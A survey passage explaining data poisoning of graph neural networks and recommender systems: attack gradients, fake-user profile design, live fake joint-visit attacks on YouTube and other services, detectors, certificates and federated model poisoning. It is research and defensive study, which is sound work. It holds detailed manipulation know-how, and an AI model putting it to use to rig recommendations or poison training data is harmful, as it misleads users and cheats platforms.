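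Mujkanovic and colleagues scored each network under attacks on overall accuracy by how far its accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores edges, across a range of attack budgets. For attacks on single nodes, they used the share of targets still classified correctly. Scores were about 40% lower on average against the new attacks than against the standard ones. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most of the others made little difference. Two kept some advantage in certain settings: GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the usual average over neighbours with a kind of median.

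Ngo and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found GNNGuard very effective on citation graphs. When the attacker changed one edge of Cora with Nettack, misclassification was 33% for an undefended GCN and 7% with GNNGuard. But the attackers in that comparison did not know which defence they faced. Ngo and colleagues also adapted one attack, PR-BCD, to the defences and found only marginal differences. This is weak evidence that GNNGuard would resist a determined attacker, because Mujkanovic and colleagues often had to modify an attack in several ways before it worked. GNNGuard probably helps against someone who uses a standard attack without knowing the defence is there.

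Similarity filters also depend on homophily. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge. Every attack failed because changing edges couldn't affect its predictions, but GNNGuard also couldn't learn anything from the real edges. RUNG, the best defence on heterophilous graphs, kept the success rate of one-edge attacks on Squirrel below 3% at test time, but poisoning attacks still succeeded against 6–21% of targets.

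Adversarial training could reinforce the attacker's changes if the graph is already poisoned. The victim has no clean graph to start from, so the training teaches the network to give stable predictions near the poisoned one.

### When the new prediction may be right

Researchers count a changed prediction as an error because they assume the target's true class has stayed the same. For images, a limit on pixel changes makes this assumption plausible, since a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. A limit on edge changes makes it less plausible for graphs, particularly when the target node has very few edges.

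Suppose there are two classes, 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, and a paper's text makes class A twice as likely as class B. One edge to an A paper multiplies the odds by four, to 8 to 1 in favour of A. An attacker adds three edges to B papers, which is Nettack's budget for a node with one edge. Each added edge divides the odds by four, so the final odds are 8 to 1 in favour of B. Even an ideal classifier that treats the edges as genuine would now predict B. If the paper had started with 20 edges to A papers, three false edges would leave A overwhelmingly more likely, and changing the prediction would be an obvious mistake.

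Whether B is correct depends on what the classes mean. Forged citations do not change a paper's topic, so B is wrong if the classes are topics, though no classifier could be expected to do better unless it detected the forgery. If the class depends on the links, as membership of a social group might, the attack may have changed the true class. High success rates against low-degree nodes are therefore not always evidence of a fault in the graph neural network.

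Nettack limits changes to the degree distribution, but Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that this distribution has no clear connection to the class of any one node. They limit only the number of changed edges.

### Certificates for graphs

In the five-label example, it was possible to prove that no single flip would succeed. Two certificates extend this kind of calculation to neural networks by assuming that the networks are very wide. As a network's layers become wider, each parameter needs to change less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network behaves like a simpler model that compares nodes using a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. For two classes, the target's score is then:

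score = Σ yᵢαᵢK(t, i)

The sum runs over the labelled nodes i, yᵢ is the label of node i (+1 or −1), K(t, i) is the similarity between the target t and node i, and αᵢ is a weight found in training. These weights can change when a label changes, unlike the contributions in the five-label example, so the combined effect of several flips is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote the conditions that the trained weights satisfy as linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for which labels are flipped. A solver can then search all permitted sets of flips and either find one that changes the prediction, which is a working attack, or certify that none does. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but cannot change features or edges. The calculation is practical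 for graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Gosch and colleagues applied the same approach to changes in features. Their attacker can change the features of a limited set of nodes, each by a limited amount, but not the labels or edges. The certificate can also cover backdoors, in which the attacker changes the target's features too. Changing features alters the similarities K. The method can only bound K from above and below, so it may fail to certify some predictions that are safe. Both guarantees apply exactly to infinitely wide networks, which networks of ordinary width only approximate.

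Neither certificate covers false edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers false edges, false labels or both by dividing the edges, labels or both among separate classifiers that vote, much as Levine and Feizi divided images. If only edges are at risk, each classifier gets all the features and labels but only a share of the edges. This method doesn't require wide networks, but when labels are scarce, dividing them leaves each classifier with few to learn from. In a graph the size of Cora-ML with labels for 30% of its nodes, 50 classifiers would have about 15 labels each to learn seven classes. The method uses label propagation during training, which may partly compensate.

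## How fake users change a recommender system

A recommender system also learns from a graph, whose edges link users to the items they have rated, bought or watched. Attackers usually add fake users to this graph instead of changing the edges between existing nodes, because anyone can open an account.

Researchers usually write the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry may hold explicit feedback, such as a rating from one to five stars, or implicit feedback, such as a 1 for a click. With implicit feedback, a blank does not imply dislike, since the user may never have seen the item. Most entries are blank. MovieLens-100K, a standard set of film ratings, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, which leaves 94% of the table empty. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) also used a set of Amazon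 video ratings in which 99.9% of the table is empty.

Collaborative filtering predicts the missing entries from the behaviour of other users. The service then shows each user a top-N list, which contains the N items with the highest predicted scores among those the user has not yet rated. Researchers measure an attack on a target item t by its hit ratio:

HR@N(t) = real users with t in their top-N list / all real users

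Every list has N places, so the hit ratios of all the items add up to N, and promoting one item takes places from others. An attacker can demote a rival's product by promoting other items above it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates both promotion and demotion with sellers. A platform's competitors may prefer an availability attack, which makes everyone's recommendations worse.

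### Why attackers add users

To change a real user's ratings, an attacker has to break into the account or trick the user's browser into sending false requests, which is hard on a large scale. But a service that relies on strangers for its data cannot simply refuse new accounts. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that pay people a small fee for each fraudulent rating. Many services also publish their users' ratings, so an attacker can collect much of the training data before choosing the poisons.

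A fake user usually gives the target item the highest possible rating and also rates up to n other items, called fillers. Without fillers, the fake user would share no rated items with people who have not rated the target, so the system would have no basis for recommending the target to them. The poisoning budget consists of the number of fake users, often stated as a share of the real ones, and the limit n.

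The attacker wants the profiles that maximise the target's hit ratio within this budget, but cannot try every combination. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) tested an attack with 131 fake users and about 14,000 venues, which involves more than 1.8 million yes-or-no choices.

### Hand-made profiles

Early attacks used simple rules to fill in the profiles. In a random attack, the attacker picks filler items at random and gives them ratings close to the average of all ratings in the table. In an average attack, the fillers are also random, but each gets a rating close to its own average, so the fake user's ratings resemble those of more real users. A bandwagon attack includes some popular items, which many real users have also rated.

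These rules require little knowledge of the data and none of the algorithm. Wang and colleagues point out that the rules' fixed patterns also make the profiles predictable.

Fang and colleagues found that their bandwagon attack did no better than the random attack. This may be because they chose items with high average ratings instead of items that many people had rated. In a sparse ratings table, an item can have a perfect average from a single five-star rating.

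### A list based on joint visits

An attacker who knows how a system makes its recommendations can often work out how many fake visits an attack needs. Some services show beside each item a list of other items its visitors looked at, ranked by joint visits, the number of visitors who looked at both. Suppose the list beside a camping stove shows five items, with 40, 31, 25, 18 and 12 joint visits. To get a new item onto the list, the attacker needs 13 fake joint visits. For the list beside a popular phone, where the last item has 5,000 joint visits, the attacker needs 5,001.

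The same 5,001 visits would get the new item onto 384 lists like the stove's. If the phone's page has 10,000 views a day and each of those 384 less popular pages has 40, the 384 pages have 15,360 views in total. An attacker would therefore get more views from the less popular pages.

Demoting an item can take more fake joint visits than promoting one. To remove the third item from the stove's list, the attacker must raise three more items above its 25 joint visits. The two items listed below it need 8 and 14 more, and an unlisted item with 11 needs 15 more, for a total of 37.

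If all the real counts doubled, a new item would need 25 fake joint visits with the stove and 10,001 with the phone. The number of poisons needed grows almost in proportion to the amount of clean data, as in the classifier with two means. However, the attacker may not need any accounts, because some of these systems count visits from unregistered users.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation describes each user i by a short list of numbers, the vector uᵢ, and each item j by a vector vⱼ. The predicted rating is their inner product, uᵢ · vⱼ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, studied an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. With real ratings M and fake ratings M̃, the victim solves a problem of this form:

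min over u, ũ and v of Σ (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ · vⱼ)² + Σ (M̃ᵢⱼ − ũᵢ · vⱼ)² + λ(Σ‖uᵢ‖² + Σ‖ũᵢ‖² + Σ‖vⱼ‖²)

The first sum covers the real ratings and the second covers the fake ones. ũ stands for the fake users' vectors, and λ sets the penalty on large vectors. Real and fake users share only the item vectors, so the fake ratings can affect real users only by changing those vectors.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each item vector is zero. If the user vectors stay fixed, the effect of one fake rating on its item is:

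∂vⱼ/∂M̃ᵢⱼ = (λI + S)⁻¹ ũᵢ

I is the identity matrix, and S is the sum of uuᵀ over everyone, real or fake, who rated item j. To promote a target t, the attacker wants to maximise G, the sum of its predicted ratings over all real users. The gradient of that goal is:

∂G/∂M̃ᵢₜ = (Σ uₖ) · (λI + S)⁻¹ ũᵢ

The sum runs over all real users k.

Suppose each vector is a single number and λ is 1. Four real users, each with the number 1, have given the target 2 stars. The target's number is then (4 × 2)/(1 + 4) = 1.6, which is the rating the system predicts for any user whose number is 1. If a fake user with the number 2 then gives the target 5 stars, the target's number rises to (8 + 10)/(5 + 4) = 2. With 400 such real users instead of four, the same fake rating would raise the target's number only from 1.995 to 2. The fake rating lowers the prediction for a real user with the opposite taste, whose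 number is −1.

The attack starts with fake users who give random ratings to randomly chosen filler items. At each step, the attacker fits the model, changes the fake ratings in the direction of the gradient and clips them to the permitted range. A second version adds a term that keeps each rating close to what real users give that item, and adds random noise at each step. The fake profiles from this second version did slightly less damage but were harder to detect.

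Li and colleagues also gave the attacker other goals. An availability attack maximises the total squared change in predictions for items that users have not rated. The attacker can also combine goals, for example by promoting one item while keeping the other predictions as stable as possible. In tests on MovieLens, both versions of the attack did better than random ratings of random items.

### Random walks

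Some recommenders work directly on the user-item graph, with each rating as the weight of an edge. To make recommendations for a user, the system simulates a walk that starts from them. At each step, the walk returns to the user with probability α and otherwise follows an edge, choosing edges with high ratings more often. In the long run, the probabilities p of being at each node satisfy:

p = (1 − α)Qp + αe

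Q holds the probabilities of moving between nodes, and e is 1 for the starting user and 0 elsewhere. The system recommends the unrated items with the highest probabilities.

Suppose a film has nine real five-star ratings and a fake user adds a tenth, while also giving five stars to nine other fillers and the target. Ignoring returns to the start, a walk that reaches the film moves to the fake user one time in 10, and from there to the target one time in 11. If the film had 99 real ratings, the walk would reach the fake user only one time in 100. Using the more popular film as a filler connects the target to 11 times as many users, but a walk that reaches the film is a tenth as likely to continue to the target, which may be too little to get the target onto those users' lists. Adding fillers also connects the fake user to more people but makes a move from the fake user to the target less likely.

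Fang and colleagues' 2018 attack finds good fillers by optimisation. It adds one fake user at a time:

1. Give the fake user an edge to every item, with a weight that can be any number from 0 to the maximum rating.
2. For each real user who has not rated the target, compare its probability with that of every item on their list, and compute a loss that falls as the target overtakes them.
3. Change the weights to lower the total loss and a penalty on large weights, and repeat until they settle.
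4. Keep the n items with the largest weights as fillers.
5. Give the target the maximum rating, and give each filler a rating typical of what real users gave it.

For step 3, the attacker differentiates the equation for p, which gives another set of linear equations to solve. This recommender has no trained parameters, so the derivative includes the whole effect of the fake ratings on p.

The final ratings follow the same rule as in the average attack, so the two attacks differ only in their fillers. The table shows HR@10 when there were 3% as many fake users as real ones and each fake user rated ten fillers. Unpopular targets had at most five ratings.

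| Target | Attack | MovieLens-100K | Amazon video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Random | Average | 0.38% | 14.72% |
| Random | Optimised fillers | 1.34% | 18.28% |
| Unpopular | None | 0% | 0.01% |
| Unpopular | Average | 0% | 13.58% |
| Unpopular | Optimised fillers | 1.04% | 17.27% |

On MovieLens, choosing the fillers well made a large relative difference, but the target still reached few users. On the Amazon data, random fillers alone produced most of the effect. Fang and colleagues suspect that sparse data are easier to attack, partly because it is easier to make fake users who resemble many real ones.

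The 3% budget also meant different numbers of fake ratings on the two datasets. The fake users supplied about 310 ratings on MovieLens, equal to 0.3% of the real ratings, and about 1,670 on the Amazon data, equal to 3.4%.

### Choosing which users to influence

Li and colleagues' attack tries to change predicted ratings, but a higher prediction is worth nothing to a seller if the item still misses the list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, therefore attacked matrix factorisation with a loss based on the lists themselves:

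loss = Σᵤ Σᵢ g(r̂ᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤₜ), where g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b))

The sums run over users u and the items i on each user's list, and r̂ is a predicted rating. With b set to 0.01, g is close to 1 when a listed item is clearly ahead of the target and close to 0 when it is clearly behind. The loss is therefore roughly the number of listed items ahead of the target. Its gradient comes mostly from items whose predicted ratings are close to the target's, where a small change in the predictions can change the order.

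The attack also concentrates on the 400 real users who most affect the target's predicted ratings. It finds them with an influence function, which estimates how a prediction would change if one training record were removed, without retraining the model. For a rating with training loss ℓ, the estimated change in a prediction r̂ is:

change ≈ (1/E) ∇r̂ · H⁻¹∇ℓ

E is the number of ratings, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. A user's influence is the total size of these changes over all their ratings and all predictions for the target. Fang and colleagues define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so picking users greedily always finds the most influential group of 400. They prove only that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible total.

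The next table shows HR@10 with fake users equal to 0.5% of the real ones, which is about 44 accounts for Amazon Music and 58 for Yelp.

| Attack | Amazon Music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| Li and colleagues, realistic profiles | 10.21% | 17.57% |
| List-based loss, all users | 13.55% | 23.04% |
| List-based loss, 400 random users | 9.42% | 16.47% |
| List-based loss, 400 influential users | 15.21% | 22.62% |

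The new loss accounts for most of the improvement over Li and colleagues' attack. Restricting the loss to influential users made the attack slightly stronger on Amazon Music and slightly weaker on Yelp. With ten times as many fake users, the realistic profiles reached 57% and 64%, and the new attack reached 60% and 68%. Careful optimisation therefore mattered most when the attacker had few accounts.

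### Deep recommenders

Neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF) also gives each user and item a vector, but it combines an inner product with a neural network that can learn more complicated relationships, so the equations for the minimum no longer give a simple formula for the effect of a fake rating.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate, which they call the poison model, and modified it to behave like a recommender that already promotes the target. They then used the ratings it predicted for each fake user to choose that user's filler items. Gradient cancelling against image classifiers similarly starts with the damaged model that the attacker wants.

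When fake users numbered 5% of real users, the attack gave randomly chosen target items a hit ratio of 0.99% on MovieLens-1M, about 1.2 times that of the best earlier attack. When the attacker knew only 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio was still 0.92%. On Last.fm, a music dataset, the same proportion of fake users got unpopular items recommended to about 52.6 times as many people as before. Such multiples can overstate the effect, because an unpopular item starts with a hit ratio close to zero.

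### Gradients that leave out retraining

Tang and colleagues argued that attacks on recommenders had been weaker than necessary because they used the wrong gradient. If P is the fake data, θ the trained parameters and A the attacker's loss, the full derivative is:

dA/dP = ∂A/∂P + (∂A/∂θ)(dθ/dP)

The first term is the effect of the fake data while the parameters stay fixed, and the second is the effect of retraining. In most recommenders that use user and item vectors, the predictions depend on the data only through those vectors, so the first term is zero and the fake data affects predictions only through retraining.

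They write that earlier attacks ignored the second term completely. This is too strong for Li and colleagues' formula, which accounts for how fake ratings change an item's vector but holds the user vectors fixed when calculating that change. As a result, a filler rating appears to have no effect on the target's predicted ratings, although it helps determine the fake user's vector.

In the one-number example, the fake user with the number 2 raised the target from 1.6 to 2. Suppose the attacker gives one filler a higher rating, and retraining changes the fake user's number from 2 to 3. The target's number is then (8 + 15)/(5 + 9) = 1.64, so the attack loses almost all its effect. A user with the number 3 already has a predicted rating of 5 for an item at 1.67, so their five-star rating can't pull the target above 1.67. A gradient that leaves out the change in the fake user's number doesn't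 account for this loss.

The attacker can differentiate through all of training, as in Metattack, or save memory by differentiating through only the last few steps. Tang and colleagues compared the two on an artificial dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The target's HR@10 was 56.8% using all 100 steps and 36.8% using only the last five.

Results were less consistent on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to real venues. When the surrogate was matrix factorisation, an attack that went back through the last 10% of training steps usually transferred to other recommenders much better than one that used only the first term. When the surrogate was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, including those steps generally did not help. With fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, the better factorisation attack raised the share of users whose top 50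 recommendations included at least one of five unpopular venues from 0.05% to 1.83% on the model it was designed for, and from 0.18% to 1.75% on NeuMF.

### Learning from the recommendations

All these gradients require a copy of the victim or a surrogate, and usually a large part of the ratings table. An attacker who has neither can still submit profiles and look at what the service recommends. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2020 attack by Song and colleagues, known as PoisonRec, uses the reward signal of reinforcement learning. The attacker is now the learning agent, and the recommender is its environment. An attack of this kind repeats four steps:

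1. Build fake profiles by choosing their items one at a time.
2. Submit them and wait for the system to learn from them.
3. Count how often the target appears in the recommendations shown to a set of accounts.
4. Use the count as a reward, and make the choices that led to high counts more likely next time.

The attacker needs no derivative, but the reward may contain little information at first. If the target's hit ratio is 0.2% and the attacker can see 100 users' lists, there is an 18% chance that it appears on any of them. With 1,000 lists, the attacker would expect two appearances. Doubling the hit ratio would raise that to four, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The attack is also slow if the service retrains once a day, because 100 rounds then take more than three months. Fake profiles from failed rounds stay in the data unless the attacker or the service removes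 them.

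## When attacks on recommender systems succeed

In experiments on Amazon Music, Fang and colleagues used about 44 fake accounts to get an item onto roughly 1,300 real users' recommendation lists. Huang and colleagues used 47 fake accounts on MovieLens-100K, and an unpopular film reached about 19 people. The studies attacked different recommenders and used different data, and both differences affect how much a fake account can achieve.

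### Popular and unpopular targets

Huang and colleagues promoted randomly chosen items and unpopular items, which had fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K or fewer than 12 on Last.fm. Each fake user rated 30 filler items. The table shows the hit ratio for ten-item lists.

| Fake users, share of real users | MovieLens-100K, random | MovieLens-100K, unpopular | Last.fm, random | Last.fm, unpopular |
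|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 0.34% | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 0.19% | 0.68% | 0.26% |
| 3% | 1.00% | 1.11% | 1.44% | 0.86% |
| 5% | 1.51% | 2.06% | 2.43% | 1.61% |

With few fake users, unpopular items were recommended to fewer people than random items. On MovieLens, unpopular items overtook random ones at 3% fake users. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because an item with few ratings has few similar items competing with it for places in recommendation lists. On Last.fm, unpopular items still reached fewer people than random ones.

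Some services favour unpopular items by design. According to Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, YouTube chose which videos to list beside video i by dividing joint visits by popularity:

score(i, j) = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢwⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of joint visits, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the two videos' total views. Suppose the last video on a list has 5,000 views and 50 joint visits, or 0.01 joint visits per view. A new video with 100 views displaces it after 2 fake joint visits, but one with 20,000 views needs 203. YouTube left out videos with very few views, so an attacker might first have to add enough fake views for the video to be included.

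### Sparse data and profile length

Like Fang and colleagues in 2018, Huang and colleagues suspect that sparse data are easier to attack, which would explain why their attack promoted randomly chosen target items more on Last.fm. But their fake profiles had a fixed length, so the fake ratings made up a larger share of the sparser dataset. The average user had 106 ratings on MovieLens-100K and 52 on Last.fm, so adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones increased the number of ratings by about 1.5% on MovieLens and 3% on Last.fm.

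*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each fake profile as many interactions as the average real one, and the attack no longer worked better on sparser data. It used Tang and colleagues' attack with 1% fake users against matrix factorisation. The hit ratio rose by 21% of its original value on MovieLens-1M, where real users had filled 1.17% of the table, but by only 13% on Gowalla and Amazon-book, where they had filled 0.24% and 0.06%. The datasets also differ in size and subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate sparsity either, but profile length could explain much of the earlier pattern.

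Longer profiles don't always help the attacker. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of filler items from 10 to 50, their attack on MovieLens-100K worked best with 20. On Last.fm, the hit ratio fell and then rose as the number increased. They suspect that a short profile has little influence, while a long one can include items that compete with the target.

### Knowing only some of the ratings

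An attacker who collects public ratings will usually miss some. On MovieLens-1M, with 5% fake users, Huang and colleagues compared attackers who knew all the ratings with attackers who knew 30% of them. Their own attack was only slightly less effective with partial knowledge, while the bandwagon attack's hit ratio fell from 0.80% to 0.60% and that of an attack designed for matrix factorisation fell from 0.60% to 0.40%.

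The random attack stayed at 0.69%, so it did worse than the bandwagon attack when the attacker had full knowledge and better when the attacker had partial knowledge. The bandwagon attack has to identify popular items, which is harder with fewer ratings.

### When the surrogate is the wrong model

Attackers rarely know which recommender a service uses. Xie and colleagues made fake profiles with WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and other implicit feedback, and tested them on five recommenders. Like WRMF, BPR uses user and item vectors, but it learns from pairs of items. The last three recommenders in the table are graph neural networks. The attack added about 60 fake users to MovieLens-1M. A hit means at least one of five target films appeared in a user's top 20 recommendations.

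| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | Same attack with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

Without SharpAP, the attack raised the hit ratio by 1.29 percentage points on WRMF and by at most 0.74 on the other recommenders. As a proportion of the original hit ratio, however, the increase was largest on SimGCL.

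SharpAP, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, makes profiles that depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters. If P is the fake data, θ′(P) the trained surrogate and A the attacker's loss, the attacker solves:

min over P of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of A(θ′(P) + Δ)

After training the surrogate, the attacker shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, improves the fake profiles against this shifted model, and repeats. Each round needs only one extra gradient calculation.

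SharpAP's mathematical justification assumes that the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. This may not hold for a recommender with a different architecture, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. SharpAP improved all five attacks that Xie and colleagues combined it with, on each of three datasets.

The best attack can also depend on the recommender model being attacked. On the Amazon-book dataset, DADA, an attack that concentrates on easily influenced users from different groups, beat Li and colleagues' older attack against WRMF, with a hit ratio of 0.191% compared with 0.179%. Against SimGCL, the older attack did better, with 0.217% compared with DADA's 0.197%. The dataset matters too, as DADA did better against SimGCL on MovieLens-1M.

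*RecAD* (Wang, 2023) attributes unfair comparisons between attacks to the lack of a recognised benchmark. A shared benchmark would help, but these reversals suggest that it would need to cover several datasets and recommenders, and that a single ranking could mislead.

### Ten accounts or fewer

On a service with a million users, a 1% budget means 10,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested budgets of 0.1% and 0.05%. The attack first finds an item that is easy to recommend to the chosen users. The fake profiles promote this item and also contain the target item, so the recommender learns to associate the two.

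On a set of Amazon book ratings, ten fake users raised the target's hit ratio from 0% to 1.14% among users with similar tastes. Under Tang and colleagues' attack, which promotes the target directly, the hit ratio stayed at 0%. All the hit ratios for this group are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests that it contained about 1,050 users, so 1.14% would be 12 users. Among randomly chosen users, whose tastes have less in common, the hit ratio reached only 0.40%.

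The results with a single fake user are less convincing. On MovieLens-1M, one fake user raised the hit ratio by 0.38 percentage points. But two sets of measurements without any attack differed by 0.47 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

Mao and colleagues write that earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% fake users, but Fang and colleagues' attack succeeded on the Amazon Music dataset with 0.5%.

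Attackers can also use fewer fake accounts by choosing which users to influence. *UBA*, the method in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), divides a limited number of fake users among the chosen real users, because some are harder to influence than others.

### Attacks on live services

Yang, Gong and Cai used one computer to test fake joint visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each service, they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, spent about a week estimating how the lists worked, and attacked for three weeks. A script opened pairs of pages at irregular intervals. A VPN costing about $10 a month hid the computer's IP address.

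An attack on YouTube made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours and let each video play for about three minutes. By the end, each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had over 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, so they don't show how many people later saw or clicked on the promoted video.

The other services were harder to attack, for different reasons:

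- eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts. It also hid view counts, and a smaller share of the attempts succeeded than on YouTube.
- Amazon listed items by joint visits only beside products that sold slowly. For other products it used joint purchases, which an attacker would have to pay for.
- Yelp showed only three places on each list, and some of them never changed, perhaps because they were advertisements. A promoted restaurant still appeared beside more than 20 others.
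- LinkedIn required detailed personal information, so the researchers used five real accounts. A promoted person appeared on about 15 more lists.

These results are almost a decade old and don't show that the same services are vulnerable today. Google had already described a deep learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang, Gong and Cai did not know whether their attack would work on it.

The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake visits, so an attacker who waits for each result before making the next change could make only about 10 to 21 changes in three weeks. More frequent updates would let the attacker learn faster, but would also let the service remove the effects of fake accounts sooner. Laboratory experiments usually train the victim on a fixed dataset, so they cannot measure how update frequency affects an attack. Mao and colleagues partly allowed for new data by using half the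 users to design their profiles and training the victim on all the users.

### What simulations leave out

An attacker on a real service has to open accounts and make each click or rating without triggering limits on speed or on registrations from one address, whereas in a simulation they can add 60 complete profiles to a file. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a small budget still faces the cost of registration and the risk from bot and fraud detection.

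During the 2017 study, none of the five live services used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated visits. Yang, Gong and Cai recommend CAPTCHAs, although attackers can pay people to solve them. The researchers also simulated a service that showed a range instead of each item's exact view count. With ranges 2,000 views wide, the attack reached about 40% fewer people.

Many large services use collaborative filtering only to select candidates, then rank them again using other information such as price, location or freshness. An item that an attack gets recommended in a simulation may therefore never be shown to real users. If users ignore a promoted item, a service that learns from ignored recommendations may stop showing it, but real clicks could keep it recommended after the fake accounts are gone.

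### Finding fake profiles

A service can look for accounts whose ratings differ from those of ordinary users. One common measure, for a user u who has rated the items Iᵤ, is:

RDMA(u) = (1/|Iᵤ|) Σ |rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵢ| / cᵢ

Here rᵤᵢ is the user's rating of item i, r̄ᵢ is that item's average rating, and cᵢ is its number of ratings. Giving 5 stars to an item that averages 2 adds 1 to the sum if the item has three ratings, but only 0.01 if it has 300. Promoting an unpopular item with a poor average is therefore risky.

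Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage detector. A classifier first uses RDMA and similar measures to select suspicious users. The detector then looks for items with unusually many top ratings from these suspects, and removes the suspects who gave them. When there are very few fake users, missing some in the first stage can leave too few top ratings to identify the target item, in which case the detector removes none of the fake users.

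The next table shows the results on MovieLens-100K with 47 fake users and random targets. Without an attack, the hit ratio was 0.25%.

| Attack | Fake users missed | Real users removed | Hit ratio, no detector | Hit ratio, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.78% | 0.20% |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.90% | 0.31% |
| Huang and colleagues | 23.4% | 12.9% | 1.51% | 0.67% |

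The paper's own attack imitates real users by drawing each filler item's rating from the range that real users give it, and by not choosing the same filler items too often. The detector still prevented most of the increase in hit ratio, but it also removed about 120 of the 943 real users, which few services would accept.

The test also favoured the detector, because Huang and colleagues trained it separately for each attack, using 300 fake profiles made by that attack. A service facing a new attack would not have such examples. Most detection methods assume that some properties of the attack are known in advance, according to *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics for Recommender Systems* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020).

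### The cost of looking ordinary

Imitating real users also makes an attack weaker. Top ratings for the target are the clearest sign of a promotion attack, so Huang and colleagues included the target only in profiles where it was among the highest-scoring items. With 47 fake users, the hit ratio was then 0.64% instead of 1.51%, and the three other attacks no longer had any effect.

Fillers involve a similar trade-off between making a profile look ordinary and connecting the target to the right users. Suppose each profile has room for 38 fillers, and 28 of them only make it look ordinary. The other ten can connect the target to the right users, so 50 accounts provide 500 useful connections instead of 1,900. The attacker would need 190 accounts to reach 1,900, and 190 top ratings for an obscure item would attract attention.

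### Training that tolerates fake data

A service can also keep suspicious records but reduce their influence. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes methods that learn how much weight to give each record, train several models that correct one another, or add information such as text and images.

In the earlier example with one number per user, a fake five-star rating raised the target's number from 1.6 to 2. If the service gives that rating a quarter of the normal weight, the number rises only to (8 + 2.5)/(5 + 1) = 1.75. But the same rule would also reduce the influence of an honest user with unusual tastes.

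*PORE* (2023) aims to prove a limit on the damage an attack can do, rather than to improve average results. It measures damage by how many of a user's original recommendations survive. Such a guarantee protects less against promotion than against general damage, because the attacker's item can take the tenth place even if nine of ten recommendations are certain to survive.

### Sending model updates instead of ratings

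In a federated recommender, each user's device keeps its own ratings, trains the model on them and sends parameter changes to a central server, which combines the updates. An attacker who controls some devices can send any update, including one that no set of ratings would produce. Researchers call this model poisoning. PipAttack and FedRecAttack, both from 2022, use it to promote items.

A direct update can shift the target's number much more than a fake five-star rating, whose effect is limited. Suppose the number is 1.6, the attacker wants it to be 3, and the server averages the updates from 100 devices. If the other 99 leave the number unchanged, one device can raise it by 1.4 in a single round by sending an update of +140.

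The server can limit the size of each update. If the largest permitted change is 1, the attacker can move the target by at most 0.01 per round and needs at least 140 rounds, during which honest updates may pull it back.

In federated training, the attacker also can't collect other users' ratings from the server, which makes it harder to choose an effective update. But the server doesn't see the ratings either, so it can't use a detector like the one Huang and colleagues tested. It has to look for unusual updates instead, which is difficult because honest updates also vary with people's tastes.

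### Recommenders that read text and look at images

Some recommenders learn from reviews, product descriptions or pictures as well as from clicks. This gives sellers another way to promote an item, because they usually write its description. Rewriting the description after training is a test-time attack, but if the service later trains on the new description, it can also poison the training data.

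Fake users can post reviews as well as ratings. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a language model to write reviews for fake profiles, and tests the profiles on recommenders that use reviews and on others that use only ratings.

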